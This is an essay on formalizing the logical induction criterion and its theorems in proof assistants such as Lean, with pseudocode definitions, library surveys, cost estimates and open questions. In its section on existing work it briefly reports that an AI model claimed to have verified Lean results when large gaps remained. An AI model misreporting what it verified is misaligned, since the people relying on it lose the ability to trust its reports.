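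## What must be defined before the criterion can be stated in a proof assistant?

Some of the results about successors exist only as sketches or in a self-published manuscript, and a proof assistant could check whether their proofs are correct. Someone would first have to write the logical induction criterion in the assistant's language. Most of it fits on a page and uses nothing more advanced than lists, rational numbers and truth values. The exception is "efficiently computable", which is probably more work to define than everything else combined.

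### The definitions on one page

The code below resembles Lean but leaves out details that Lean requires. `Nat` is the type of whole numbers from 0 up, `Rat` is the type of rational numbers, and `Prop` is the type of statements. Comments follow a double hyphen and mark each definition as easy or as involving a choice.

```
-- Sentences and worlds: easy
inductive Sentence
  | atom (i : Nat)
  | not  (φ : Sentence)
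  | and  (φ ψ : Sentence)

def World := Nat → Bool              -- a truth value for each atom

def truth (W : World) : Sentence → Rat
  | atom i  => if W i then 1 else 0
  | not φ   => 1 - truth W φ
  | and φ ψ => truth W φ * truth W ψ

-- Deductive process: easy
structure Process where
  D     : Nat → Finset Sentence      -- a finite set for each day
  grows : ∀ n, D n ⊆ D (n + 1)

def Plausible (D : Process) (n : Nat) (W : World) : Prop :=
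  ∀ φ ∈ D n, truth W φ = 1
```

"Or" and "if-then" can be built from "not" and "and". Garrabrant and colleagues first define a world as any assignment of truth values to all sentences, then pick out the assignments that respect the connectives. The code assigns values only to atoms and calculates the values of other sentences from them, so every world respects the connectives automatically. Others have formalized this kind of material before. Formalized Formal Logic lists, among other projects, Floris van Doorn's treatment of propositional logic in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq.

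Prices and traders come next.

```
-- Prices, between 0 and 1: a choice (rational or real?)
def Prices := Nat → Sentence → Rat   -- day, then sentence

-- Expressible features: a choice (how to store them?)
inductive Feature
  | price (φ : Sentence) (day : Nat)
  | const (q : Rat)
  | add   (a b : Feature)
  | mul   (a b : Feature)
  | max   (a b : Feature)
  | recip (a : Feature)

def value (P : Prices) : Feature → Rat
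  | price φ day => P day φ
  | const q     => q
  | add a b     => value P a + value P b
  | mul a b     => value P a * value P b
  | max a b     => max (value P a) (value P b)
  | recip a     => 1 / max 1 (value P a)

-- Strategies and traders: easy
def Strategy := List (Sentence × Feature)
def Trader   := Nat → Strategy       -- day n uses prices up to day n
```

A `Feature` is a formula, and `value` calculates its numerical value from the prices. Continuity can then be proved by checking each of the six ways to build a formula, so it doesn't have to be part of the definition.

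The criterion needs only rational prices, but the existence proof uses a fixed point that may be irrational, so it makes sense to define `value` for real prices as well. Garrabrant and colleagues mention more radical alternatives to these formulas. For example, traders could receive random truth values instead of prices, each drawn according to the sentence's price. This would remove the need for features, but the definition of exploitation would then require probability theory.

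The rest is short.

```
-- Net worth and exploitation: easy
def gain (P : Prices) (W : World) (n : Nat) (S : Strategy) : Rat :=
  sum over (φ, ξ) in S of  value P ξ * (truth W φ - P n φ)

def netWorth (P : Prices) (W : World) (T : Trader) (n : Nat) : Rat :=
  sum over i ≤ n of  gain P W i (T i)

def Exploits (T : Trader) (P : Prices) (D : Process) : Prop :=
  (∃ b, ∀ n W, Plausible D n W → b ≤ netWorth P W T n) ∧
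  (∀ b, ∃ n W, Plausible D n W ∧ b < netWorth P W T n)

-- The criterion: a choice (which traders belong to C?)
def Criterion (C : Set Trader) (P : Prices) (D : Process) : Prop :=
  ∀ T ∈ C, ¬ Exploits T P D
```

The first line of `Exploits` bounds losses, and the second requires profits to be unbounded. A strategy doesn't have to store its cash term, because `gain` subtracts the price of each share.

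These definitions do not require computability. Garrabrant and colleagues build it into their markets and deductive processes, but one can instead add it as a condition to the theorems that need it. Making the trader class `C` an explicit input is also useful, because it follows immediately that a market safe against one class is safe against any smaller one.

### Where the first-order axioms go

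Peano arithmetic is a first-order theory, meaning that its sentences can say "for all x" and "there exists an x". The code has no quantifiers, and it doesn't need them. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each sentence that begins with "there exists" as an atom, along with each basic sentence such as "1+1=2", and read "for all x, …" as "there is no x such that not …". Their example is the sentence

((1+1=2) ∧ (∀x: x>0)) → (∃y: ∀z: (7>1+1) → (y+z>2)).

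It has three atoms: "1+1=2", "∃x: ¬(x>0)", and everything from "∃y" to the end. "7>1+1" would be an atom if it stood alone, but here it is inside a quantified formula, which Boolean logic treats as a single unit.

The deductive process supplies the rules for quantifiers that Boolean logic lacks. Suppose atom 17 is "there is an x for which x+0=x fails" and atom 4 is "5+0=5". The general law that x+0=x is then "not atom 17", and it should imply atom 4. Boolean logic alone can't derive this implication, so the process has to issue "if not atom 17, then atom 4" as one of its theorems. It has to issue the other axioms about quantifiers in the same way. Once it has issued enough of them, the plausible worlds that remain agree with the first-order theory.

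LIA over arithmetic receives only messages of the form "atom 92305 or atom 19666 is true". The atoms need not be about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that some could be bits in a webcam image, which the market would then also learn to predict.

The criterion and the existence theorem can both be formalized without first-order logic. First-order logic is needed for theorems about a particular theory, and especially for sentences about the market's own prices.

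### Which traders belong to the class?

The most faithful option is to define polynomial time on a model of computation, such as Turing machines:

```
def PolyTime (T : Trader) : Prop :=
  ∃ (M : Machine) (f : Polynomial), ∀ n,
    M, started on n, halts within f(n) steps
    and outputs the code of T n
```

This definition takes four lines, but it requires definitions of a machine, its step count, and an encoding of sentences, fractions and strategies as strings. That much is manageable. Most of the work comes later, because the proof of nearly every theorem about logical inductors uses a trader that exploits any market without the property in question, and someone has to prove that this trader runs in polynomial time.

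On paper, a trader's running time can be bounded in a sentence. For instance, Garrabrant and colleagues define a trader that must avoid holding too many unsettled bets. Checking whether a bet is settled can be slow, so on day n the trader gives each check at most n steps and treats the bet as unsettled if the time runs out. They observe that this takes on the order of n² steps. For a proof assistant, somebody would have to construct a machine that runs another program for a limited number of steps and then prove a bound on the machine's running time.

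A second option is to leave the class abstract and assume only what the proofs use. The appendices of Garrabrant and colleagues suggest roughly this list:

- A program can list the traders in the class.
- A trader can use its own earlier orders in its calculations.
- A trader can run a search for a limited time, for example to check whether a bet is settled.
- One trader can carry out the trades of a whole sequence of traders, if the kth makes no trade before day k and one polynomial bound covers all their running times.

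For an abstract class, the last condition would need a substitute for the polynomial bound.

This avoids counting steps, but the assumptions may contradict each other without anyone noticing. If the third item let a trader run any program to the end instead of for a limited time, the class would contain every computable trader. No program can list those, so the assumptions would be contradictory, and anything could be proved from them in Lean, including that every market is a logical inductor. Exhibiting at least one class that satisfies every assumption rules this out.

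The primitive recursive traders are a good candidate. Roughly, a function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose number of iterations is fixed before they start. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already defines these functions. A program can list them, and they include everything computable in polynomial time. A market that no primitive recursive trader exploits is therefore a logical inductor in the sense of Garrabrant and colleagues, and proving that such a market exists doesn't require defining running time.

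The drawback is that the theory would then describe different markets. A primitive recursive trader has time to calculate the 2ⁿth digit of pi on day n, so the market must learn to price "the 2ⁿth digit of pi is a 7" near 0 or 1 by that day. Its prices could stay away from 0 and 1 only for digits at positions that grow faster than any primitive recursive function. The formal theorems would also not cover markets that resist only polynomial-time traders.

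The third option is to accept any countable class of traders, meaning any sequence T¹, T², T³, …, whether or not a program can produce it. The construction of LIA still defines a sequence of price lists that none of the traders exploits. This option requires no theory of computation. If a program can produce the traders and the deductive process, the same construction gives a computable market.

But this theorem alone establishes little about good reasoning. If the class contains only a trader that never trades, every market meets the criterion. Convergence, calibration and learning from patterns all depend on particular traders being in the class. Sentences about the market's prices are a further problem if the market isn't computable, because the usual way to name those prices in arithmetic starts from the market's program.

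Someone could combine these options by proving existence for any countable class, deriving the main properties from a list of assumptions, and leaving until last the proof that the polynomial-time class satisfies those assumptions.

### Definitions that pass the checker and mean the wrong thing

A proof assistant checks that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't check whether the statement means what its author intended. One danger is an inconsistent deductive process, which eventually leaves no plausible worlds, so every market meets the criterion.

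The existence theorem remains true even if some day has no plausible world. But the theorem that prices converge becomes false, because a market over such a deductive process may switch every price between 0 and 1 forever. This theorem and others like it need the extra condition that every day has a plausible world. Garrabrant and colleagues assume consistency when they discuss these properties but not when they construct LIA, and a proof assistant would find a small gap in that construction. Budgeter scales each trade by the smallest of several numbers, one for each plausible world, so the scaling factor is undefined when there are no plausible worlds. The repair is to make no trade in that case.

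A less obvious mistake would be to replace the safe reciprocal with ordinary division, which would make the criterion impossible to meet over arithmetic. Let p be the price of a sentence and let x be max(0, 0.5 − p). Lean defines division by zero as zero, so x/x is 1 if the price is below 50 cents and 0 otherwise. A trader could then order 2·(x/x) − 1 shares, buying one share below 50 cents and selling one at 50 cents or above, so this is the discontinuous trader for whom no price clears.

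The criterion is also impossible to meet if the class contains all computable traders and the market must be computable. A trader can then run the market's program before betting on χₙ, the sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. This doesn't contradict the existence theorem for countable classes, because a trader has no program to run if the market isn't computable.

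A trader needs only somewhat more time than the market to place such bets. *The set of logical inductors is not convex*, a short forum post, uses that fact to compare two logical inductors. The first, P, can be any logical inductor, and its price for χₙ on day n can be computed in f(n) steps. The second, P′, is built so that no trader whose running time is polynomial in f(n) can exploit it. P prices χₙ near 50 cents, but P′ must price it near a dollar or near zero, because the traders it faces can compute whether χₙ is true.

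The average of the two markets is then near 75 cents when χₙ is true and near 25 cents when it is false. A polynomial-time trader can tell from the price whether χₙ is true and profit by buying at 75 cents and selling at 25, so the average of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor. The term "logical inductor" is thus less precise than it sounds, and a formal theorem should always specify its trader class.

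### What the time limit has to measure

In `PolyTime`, as in the original criterion, the time limit applies only to writing the formulas. Garrabrant and colleagues likewise call a sequence of numbers generable from the market if an efficient program can write a formula for each term, even if evaluating the formula requires prices that no efficient program can compute.

The criterion would be much weaker if a trader's efficient program had to output the numbers of shares instead of a formula that computes them from the prices. Suppose φ and "not not φ" always differ in price by ten cents, but no fast program can predict which will be cheaper each day. A trader whose formula compares the two prices can buy the cheaper one and sell the other, earning ten cents per pair of shares. A trader that has to state its numbers in advance can't reliably pick the cheaper one.

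The limit also has to be polynomial in n itself. Complexity theory usually measures running time against the length of the input, and the number 1,000 has only ten binary digits. If the limit is the square of the input's length, a trader on day 1,000 should have a million steps, but it gets only a hundred if the day is written in binary. The usual remedy is to give the machine a string of n ones, so that the input has length n.

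The type `Feature` can also make a trader's output too long, because it stores formulas as trees, in which a part that occurs twice is written out twice. Many of the traders of Garrabrant and colleagues refer to their own earlier orders. In the proof that prices converge, for instance, the trader tracks how many shares it holds to avoid overspending. If each day's formula contains a full copy of every earlier formula plus one new symbol, the lengths are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. By day 30 the formula has more than 500 million symbols. Because this growth is exponential, a polynomial-time trader would eventually be unable to write the formula down.

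An appendix by Garrabrant and colleagues avoids this by allowing named intermediate results. One of its examples has three lines:

```
v1 := (price of φ1 on day 7) + (price of φ2 on day 4)
v2 := v1 - 1
return 3 * max(v1, v2)
```

If the prices are 0.8 and 0, the result is 2.4. A trader can copy the named lines from earlier days and add a few new ones, so the text grows only polynomially. With trees instead of named lines, the criterion would look right and LIA would still exist, but the proof of convergence would fail because the trader it uses might no longer belong to the class.

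Only the length measurement needs to use the named lines. `Exploits` can keep the trees, which are easier to reason about, because both forms have the same values. The issue does not arise if the class of traders is left abstract, or if it consists of the primitive recursive traders, which have time to write out even the exponentially long trees.

Codes for lists can cause the same trouble. Mathlib turns a list into a single number by repeatedly combining two numbers into one. Each combination is about the square of the larger number, so each new item roughly doubles the number of digits. A list of thirty zeros becomes a number with about 95 million digits. This growth doesn't affect what is computable, but a definition of polynomial time can't use this code.

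### One deductive process or all of them?

Garrabrant and colleagues define the criterion relative to one deductive process. A market could therefore meet it by having that process's future theorems built in, without learning them. A universal version of the criterion requires a single method that works for every deductive process. The logical induction algorithm (LIA) is such a method, since on day n it uses only what the process has issued up to that day.

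No fixed sequence of prices can be universal, because one process may prove an atom that another refutes. The method has to take the process as input, and here the formal statement needs care. "There is a function that gives each process a suitable market" adds nothing to "each process has a suitable market", since Lean's axiom of choice turns the second statement into the first. The universal version has content only if the method's input is the list of sets issued so far:

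```
def Universal (C : Set Trader)
    (M : List (Finset Sentence) → Sentence → Rat) : Prop :=
  ∀ D, Criterion C (the prices that M sets each day from D's history) D
```

Some people who work on the theory also think that the original criterion is too strict. Suppose a process never issues anything, and a market prices every sentence as if each atom were an independent fair coin. These prices are coherent and never change. But a trader can exploit the market by buying one share of "atoms 1 to n are all true" on each day n, for 1/2ⁿ dollars, much like the trader who buys an undecidable sentence whose price halves every day. Its profit grows without limit only in the world where every atom is true, and the market's prices give that world probability zero.

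*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, another forum post, sketches a proof that no market with constant prices meets the criterion over any consistent theory to which Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies. The proof uses a tree of unprovable sentences with 2ᵐ sentences at level m, exactly one of which must be true. The prices at each level must add up to a dollar, so some sentence costs at most 1/2ᵐ dollars. Each day a trader sells what it holds and spends a dollar on the next sentence. It never loses more than that dollar, and on some days its shares could be worth 2ᵐ dollars. A reply points out that the post builds its tree from statements about consistency, some combinations of which are impossible, and suggests using self-referring sentences instead.

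A logical inductor's prices converge, but oddly, using the limiting prices from the first day does not give a logical inductor. The post suggests two ways to relax the definition of exploitation. One counts a trader's unlimited profit only if it occurs in a set of worlds with positive probability. The other requires the trader's worth to tend to infinity in some world, not just reach ever higher peaks. The reply argues that constant prices are still exploitable under the second definition. The trader that bets on fair coins exploits them, since it never sells and its worth in the all-true world keeps growing.

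A forum commenter describes unpublished work, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, on a weaker criterion that allows constant prices. Under this criterion, a trader has to actually make money to exploit the market, not just make it in some increasingly unlikely world. The commenter recalls that any method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one, though there may have been further technical assumptions. No proof seems to have been published.

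The comment doesn't define the weaker criterion formally. One natural reading is that the trader's profit must be guaranteed, so the second line of `Exploits` becomes:

```
  (∀ b, ∃ n, ∀ W, Plausible D n W → b < netWorth P W T n)
```

This version fails in the opposite way when the process is inconsistent. Once no plausible worlds are left, the condition holds for every trader, even one that never trades, so no market meets the criterion. The weaker version therefore has to be limited to consistent processes.

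Even with that limit, the two universal versions differ on this reading. For example, a method could use the fair-coin prices until the process issues a sentence, then switch to LIA's construction. If the process eventually issues a sentence, the fair-coin prices affect only finitely many days, TradingFirm's total gain stays bounded, and the method meets the original criterion. If the process never issues anything, the prices stay constant. A trader's average net worth over all truth assignments is then zero, so there is always a world in which the trader has gained nothing, and it can never guarantee a profit. So the method meets the weaker criterion for every consistent process but fails the original one when the process is silent. Either Eisenstat's theorem defines "making the money" differently, or its technical assumptions rule out processes like the silent one.

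## What must be formalized before the theorems can be machine-checked?

Once someone has chosen the definitions, the theorems about logical inductors fall into five layers:

1. For any countable list of traders, there is a market that none of them exploits.
2. If programs can produce the traders and the deductive process, a program can also compute such a market.
3. A program can list traders that include every polynomial-time one. With the first two layers, this gives the existence theorem of 2016.
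4. The prices of any logical inductor converge, become coherent, and come to reflect the patterns that efficient programs can detect.
5. A logical inductor learns to predict its own prices and to trust its later ones.

The first three layers build on one another. The belief theorems in layer 4 don't depend on them, because each theorem has the form "if a market meets the criterion, then its prices converge". One group could work on the existence proof while another worked on the belief theorems. But without an existence proof, the belief theorems might be true only because no market meets the criterion. Layer 5 needs both the belief theorems and a computable market.

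### A market that no trader on a list exploits

In the Lean-like notation of the earlier definitions, the first theorem might look like this:

```
theorem market_exists (D : Process) (T : Nat → Trader)
    (past : orders on day n use prices up to day n only) :
  ∃ P : Prices, (all prices lie between 0 and 1) ∧
    ∀ k, ¬ Exploits (T k) P D
```

In the definition of a trader, `past` was only a comment. It has to become a hypothesis here because the proof sets prices one day at a time.

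Although the theory is described in terms of markets, the proof uses almost no mathematical finance. Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, lists a large finance library called *formal-mathfin*, with 804 recorded results, 766 of them fully proved. The library covers stochastic calculus, derivative pricing and the theory of markets without arbitrage. Such theories usually start from a probability distribution over future prices. Exploitation is defined without one, using a trader's net worth in every plausible world, so very little of the library can be reused.

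The main step is to find prices at which a given trader gains nothing. If the trader deals in only one sentence, the intermediate value theorem is enough, and all the major proof libraries contain it. A project could therefore begin with markets where each day's orders all concern one sentence, which may change from day to day. This would test the definitions and most of the construction. Extending the result to many sentences would mean replacing one lemma.

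The replacement lemma needs Brouwer's fixed point theorem. John Harrison proved it in the proof assistant HOL Light (*Brouwer Fixpoint*, copyright 1998–2008), and Robert Himmelmann translated the proof for Isabelle. Both versions cover every non-empty, closed, bounded, convex set of finite dimension, so they apply directly to a cube of prices.

The Lean proof came later. When Bailey (2024) asked on Lean's discussion forum whether Mathlib had Brouwer's theorem, another user pointed to a proof in Lean 3, an older version of the language that isn't compatible with Lean 4. A year later, Lyu (2025) announced a Lean 4 proof in *Formalization of Brouwer's Fixed point Theorem*. It proves the theorem for a simplex, the generalization of a triangle to any dimension, whose points have non-negative coordinates that add up to 1. The proof lays a grid over the simplex and gives each grid point a colour.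 A counting argument shows that some small group of grid points has all the colours, and as the grid gets finer, some of these groups close in on a point z. At z, the map can change the coordinates in only one direction. Since they add up to 1 both before and after, none of them can change, so z is a fixed point.

*Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026) extends this approach to products of simplices, which include the cube that LIA needs. A price of 0.7 corresponds to the point (0.7, 0.3) on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is a one-dimensional simplex. A list of prices for k sentences is then a point in a product of k segments. The paper also uses the product theorem to prove that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, and this proof is a good template for the market proof. Nash's map raises the probability of moves that would do better than the player's current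 mixture, much as LIA's map raises the price of sentences that the trader would buy. Both formal proofs have to show that the map is continuous, obtain a fixed point, and deduce an economic property from it.

As of mid-2026, Mathlib did not include Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Morrison's *Schauder fixed-point theorem* listed it as an open proposal, with part of the combinatorics behind it already in the library. A formalization project would have to import the separate proof or wait for Mathlib's version.

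There is probably no easy way to avoid Brouwer's theorem, because the market lemma implies it, so any proof of the lemma that didn't use Brouwer's theorem would give a new proof of that theorem. Polynomials with rational coefficients are expressible features, and they approximate any continuous map on a cube arbitrarily closely. Clearing prices for a suitable trader give an approximate fixed point of such a map, and as the error shrinks to zero, these approximate fixed points yield an exact one in the limit.

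The rest of this layer is finite algebra, though the paper proof skips a few steps. For example, Budgeter takes a minimum over all plausible worlds, which requires a lemma that two worlds give a portfolio the same value if they agree on the atoms in its sentences. The formal proof can then choose one plausible world for each pattern of truth values on those atoms and take the minimum over these finitely many worlds.

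TradingFirm's infinite sum over budgets is also awkward to formalize. Instead of merging the large budgets as LIA does, a formal proof could avoid the infinite sum by starting copies late:

1. On each day s, start one new copy of each trader k from 1 to s. The copy ignores the trader's earlier trades.
2. Let G be a whole number of dollars that exceeds the value of those earlier trades, positive or negative, in every world. Give the copy a budget of G + s dollars.
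3. Give the copy a weight of 2^(−k−s) divided by its budget.

Suppose trader k exploits the market and never falls below −L dollars. Leaving out its trades before day s lowers its net worth by at most G, so if s is greater than both k and L, a copy that starts on day s never exceeds its budget and also exploits the market. Each copy can cost the firm at most 2^(−k−s) dollars, so all the copies together cost it less than a dollar, and only finitely many copies trade on any day. The prices differ from LIA's, but the same existence proof still works.

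### Turning the proof into a program

It is better to define each day's prices from the start as the first price list that MarketMaker's search accepts. The existence theorem requires only that suitable prices exist, so one could prove it by picking them with the axiom of choice, but that proof would have to be redone for layer 2.

Someone could write this search as an ordinary Lean function and run it on small examples, such as the market with two traders. But running a function in Lean does not yield a theorem that it is computable. Mathlib defines computable functions as a class of functions on whole numbers, built up by rules such as composition, recursion and unbounded search. A proof of computability has to rebuild the function from these rules. For LIA, this means giving every sentence, formula and price list a code number, and then showing that the class contains each of these operations:

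- evaluating a formula at given prices;
- checking a finite set of sentences under every combination of truth values;
- writing out the combined orders of TradingFirm;
- testing price lists until one passes.

The existence proof guarantees that the last search ends. Mathlib has the general theory for all of this, so the remaining work is bookkeeping, though there is probably a lot of it.

### Listing the polynomial-time traders

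The third layer needs machines with a step count, because on day n LIA runs machine M for at most f(n) steps. No one has to prove that the listed traders are fast, because extra traders do no harm. The definition of `PolyTime` puts every efficient trader on the list, indexed by its machine and polynomial. The remaining task is to prove that a program can simulate one step of any machine, and hence any given number of steps.

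Mathlib's definition of a machine allows any finite type to serve as the set of states, and no program can list all finite types. The formal proof therefore needs a small first step, showing that every machine behaves like one whose states are numbered from 1 to m and whose symbols are also numbered.

According to *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (2026), Mathlib defines polynomial-time computability for functions, and Lean's official computer science library adds Turing machines with a time-bounded notion of computation. Neither library defines complexity classes such as P and NP, but listing traders doesn't require them.

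Mathlib already has nearly everything needed to formalize the larger class of primitive recursive traders. It represents programs by codes with eight building blocks, only one of which allows an open-ended search. Codes without that block always halt, and they compute exactly the primitive recursive functions. Deducing the original theorem this way would still require a proof that every polynomial-time trader is primitive recursive.

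### Proving that the useful traders are fast

Formalizing the belief theorems requires reasoning about running times, because their proofs rely on particular traders being efficient. There are far fewer such traders than theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues prove many of their results first for "affine" combinations, which are portfolios of several sentences plus cash. A result about one sentence is then the special case where the portfolio contains only that sentence. In their appendix, the coherence proof for portfolios takes about two pages, and ten more results take only the next two or three. These include provability induction, belief in the consistency of a theory up to a given proof length, and learning which programs halt. A formal project should therefore begin with the portfolio versions, even though they are harder to read.

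For corollaries like these, only the list of sentences still has to be proved efficient to compute. Con(f(1)), Con(f(2)), Con(f(3)) and so on differ only in the number inserted. One lemma, that a program can quickly insert n into a fixed text, would cover both these sentences and "the nth digit of pi is a 7".

The harder efficiency proofs most closely resemble the proof of the Cook–Levin theorem, which says that satisfiability is NP-complete. That proof gives a polynomial-time program that writes a Boolean formula describing a machine's computation. A trader also needs a polynomial-time program that writes formulas, but about prices.

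*Descriptive Complexity in Lean* measures the known formal proofs of Cook–Levin by counting only the lines on which the theorem depends. For the Rocq proof by Gäher and Kunze, the counts range from 19,658 to 25,762 lines. These counts suggest that the job would be large, but most of the work would be done only once, because every trader could use the same machine model and basic lemmas about running time.

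*Descriptive Complexity in Lean* also covers Complexitylib, a project that has proved the time hierarchy theorem (machines given sufficiently more time can solve more problems). The standard proof runs one machine inside another with a clock and bounds the total time. Traders that spend at most n steps checking whether a bet is settled also need a clocked simulation with a bound on its total time, so some of Complexitylib's code may be reusable.

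Rocq has the most developed tools for this layer. The bibliography of *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026) lists much of the relevant work, including a 2019 tool by Forster and Kunze that translates Rocq functions into the call-by-value λ-calculus, a small programming language. The tool proves each translation correct and helps to establish a time bound. A later proof, also listed there, shows that this language and Turing machines can simulate each other with only polynomial slowdown. Someone could therefore write traders as ordinary Rocq functions, bound their running time in the λ-calculus, and still obtain theorems about the original class of traders. Isabelle has Balbach's 2023 proof of the Cook–Levin theorem, which uses multi-tape Turing machines.

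Polynomial time can also be defined without machines. In 2011 Sylvain Heraud and David Nowak used Coq, now called Rocq, to formalize a programming notation by Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook. In this notation the result of one recursion can't control the length of another, which prevents exponential growth. Every program in it runs in polynomial time, and every polynomial-time function has such a program. A trader written this way would need no separate time bound, but writing natural programs in the notation can take some effort.

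A second approach comes from descriptive complexity, which classifies problems by the logical language needed to describe them. Neil Immerman and Moshe Vardi showed in the 1980s that polynomial time corresponds to first-order logic with an added operator for recursive definitions, when the objects come in a fixed order. One could then call a trader efficient if such a formula, with the numbers from 1 to n as the objects, specifies the symbol at each position of its trading order for day n. *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* presents its own completeness proofs as evidence that descriptive complexity is a useful way to prove results about complexity. The approach looks attractive for simple traders but would be less convenient for traders that run other programs, since the formula would have to describe the whole computation.

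### Sentences about the market's own prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove eight results about introspection and self-trust in about five pages of their appendix, but the proofs depend on earlier theorems about coherence and expected values. Formalizing them also requires a proof that arithmetic can represent the market's prices.

Proofs of Gödel's incompleteness theorems contain most of this machinery, because they have to turn statements about proofs and programs into statements about numbers. Lawrence Paulson proved both theorems in Isabelle in 2013, using a theory of finite sets built up from the empty set, where formulas are easier to encode than in arithmetic. The Lean 4 library *Foundation* also includes both theorems, along with the completeness theorem for first-order logic. Its Reservoir listing also includes supporting material on arithmetic, such as definability and exponentiation.

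The first-order formulas in these libraries still have to be translated into sentences of the market, with each quantified formula treated as an atom. A proof also has to connect Mathlib's representation of the LIA program to a formula of arithmetic. Only layer 2 can supply this program, so that layer can't be skipped here.

The last connection concerns the diagonal lemma, which normally gives one self-referring sentence. Logical induction needs a whole sequence of them, and a fast program has to be able to write it down. A version of the lemma with a variable solves both problems. It gives a single formula χ(x) for which the theory proves, for all x at once,

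χ(x) ↔ (the price of χ(x) on day x is below p).

On the right, "χ(x)" means the sentence obtained by writing the number x into the formula. χₙ is then χ with n inserted, so the sequence is efficient by the lemma about inserting numbers into a fixed text. The proof is the usual one with an extra variable. A library with only the single-sentence version would need this small extension.

Löb's theorem and the logic of provability have formal versions too. Gross's *lob* collects two attempts to formalize Löb's theorem. One starts from axioms about provability. The other uses a program that contains a description of itself. Gross began this second attempt, which is unfinished, with Benja Fallenstein's help at a MIRI workshop in June 2015. In Lean 4, FormalizedFormalLogic's *ProvabilityLogic* was under active development in July 2026. These projects would help more with theorems about agents that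 rely on proofs than with self-trust, whose proof is an arbitrage argument about prices.

### What people have formalized so far

About a dozen searches of the web, news and research papers, up to 4 December 2026, found no finished formalization of the 2016 theory. The searches did not directly cover GitHub or Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, so an unannounced project may exist there.

They did find one partial effort, *what comes with cheap math*, a LessWrong forum post describing work with Anson Berns on when one logical inductor should trust another. The work takes an account of deference from philosophy and adapts it to logical inductors, as a model of when people can justifiably trust an AI system. The author asked Anthropic's model Claude to verify every result in Lean, but had not read the Lean proofs or even the Lean theorem statements. Instead, the author asked AI models whether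 the Lean statements matched the English ones, and studied the English proofs as one would in an ordinary paper. This exposed several big gaps between what the AI had claimed and what it had verified, and the author expects more.

The post doesn't make clear which layer the code reaches. A theorem about trust belongs with layer 5 by its subject, but its proof might assume the self-trust inequality, or assume that a market meets the criterion. Lean would accept either assumption. It can list the axioms behind a theorem, but that list leaves out assumptions made in the theorem's own statement, so anyone who wants to know what these files establish will have to read the statements. The author has published the chats, summaries and recordings so that others can continue the work.

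Researchers have made more progress with programs that read each other's code. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* formalizes nine such programs in Lean 4, with checked proofs of how they play against each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) adds no axioms to Lean's standard three. It calls Berns's ModalAgents the closest earlier work, but notes that ModalAgents does not limit proof length. When proof length is limited, some match-ups remain open, and all of them depend on whether a theory can show, within a budget of k, that a given false sentence has no proof of length k or less. A logical inductor can avoid this difficulty in the long run, because it learns to give such claims a high price without needing a short proof. A formal theory of logical inductors could therefore help this field, but for now the two could share little code beyond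 basic logic.

MIRI was interested in formal proofs about self-trust before logical induction. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a rule of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" in HOL4, a relative of HOL Light. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving this rule about itself for every φ. They therefore assumed that there is a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the system can't prove it exists, and used it to build a model of the logic inside the logic. Whatever the logic proves is true in that model, and they made sure that φ means the same thing inside the model and outside it. With an endless hierarchy of such assumptions, they extended the method to systems that replace themselves. Their work shows that a proof assistant can handle this kind of self-reference, though it relies on assumptions that logical inductors don't need.

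### How large would the project be?

No one has published an estimate of how long a formalization of logical induction would be, but another project allows a crude one. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that AI agents turned about 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean, or roughly 2,100 lines per page. At this rate, Garrabrant and colleagues' nine-page construction of LIA would take about 19,000 lines, and their fifty or so pages of appendices about 100,000. AI agents may write longer proofs than an expert would, so a careful human formalization could be much shorter.

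Reservoir's *Clawristotle* reports the costs of two smaller projects that also used AI agents. A theorem from plasma physics took 10 days, 10,445 lines and about $6,300. A theorem from algebraic geometry took 35 days and about $15,000, though it needed only 5,061 lines. The cost per line ranged from about 60 cents to $3. At those rates, the construction of LIA would cost between $11,000 and $56,000. These figures exclude the time people would need to check that the definitions mean what they should.

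Combining the libraries would also take work, because a Lean project has to compile with a single version of the language. The published files for *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* use version 4.22.0, while *ProvabilityLogic* had moved to a test release of 4.33.0 by July 2026. The Brouwer team also maintains a separate copy of its proof, which may be updated for newer versions.

A bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, is another reason to update old files. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI help, that the Collatz conjecture is false. According to IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026), Kumar then found that the same method could prove any statement. The kernel had skipped a necessary check for some nested data types, such as a type whose members contain lists of other members. Lean's developers released a corrected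 version on 28 July, the day they received a report with a short example.

The types `Sentence` and `Feature` are not nested in this way. A type for formulas with named intermediate results might be, depending on how someone writes it. Lean's kernel also has several versions in different programming languages, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others. Running a finished proof through two of them would be an easy precaution.

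## Which of the open questions can be given to a machine prover now?

A machine prover is an AI system that looks for proofs and uses a proof assistant such as Lean to check each attempt. It can't start until somebody has written the claim as a formal statement. For some open questions about logical inductors, somebody could write that statement as soon as the theory's definitions are formalized. For others, somebody must first choose something, such as a rate or a class of traders, and a few depend on words like "good" or "trust" that nobody has defined precisely.

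| Readiness | Question | Candidate statement | Still to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Is there a safe market for every countable list of traders? | For every deductive process and every sequence of traders, there is a market that none of them exploits. | Only the formal proof |
| Ready | Can a logical inductor run in polynomial time? | Over Peano arithmetic, no polynomial-time program computes a logical inductor's prices. | Only the formal proof |
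| Ready | Can prices stay constant? | Over Peano arithmetic, no market with constant prices meets the criterion. | A repair to the proof sketched on a forum |
| Ready to refute | Does the weaker universal criterion imply the original one? | A method that prevents guaranteed profits for every consistent process also meets the original criterion. | For a true version, the definition used in an unpublished proof |
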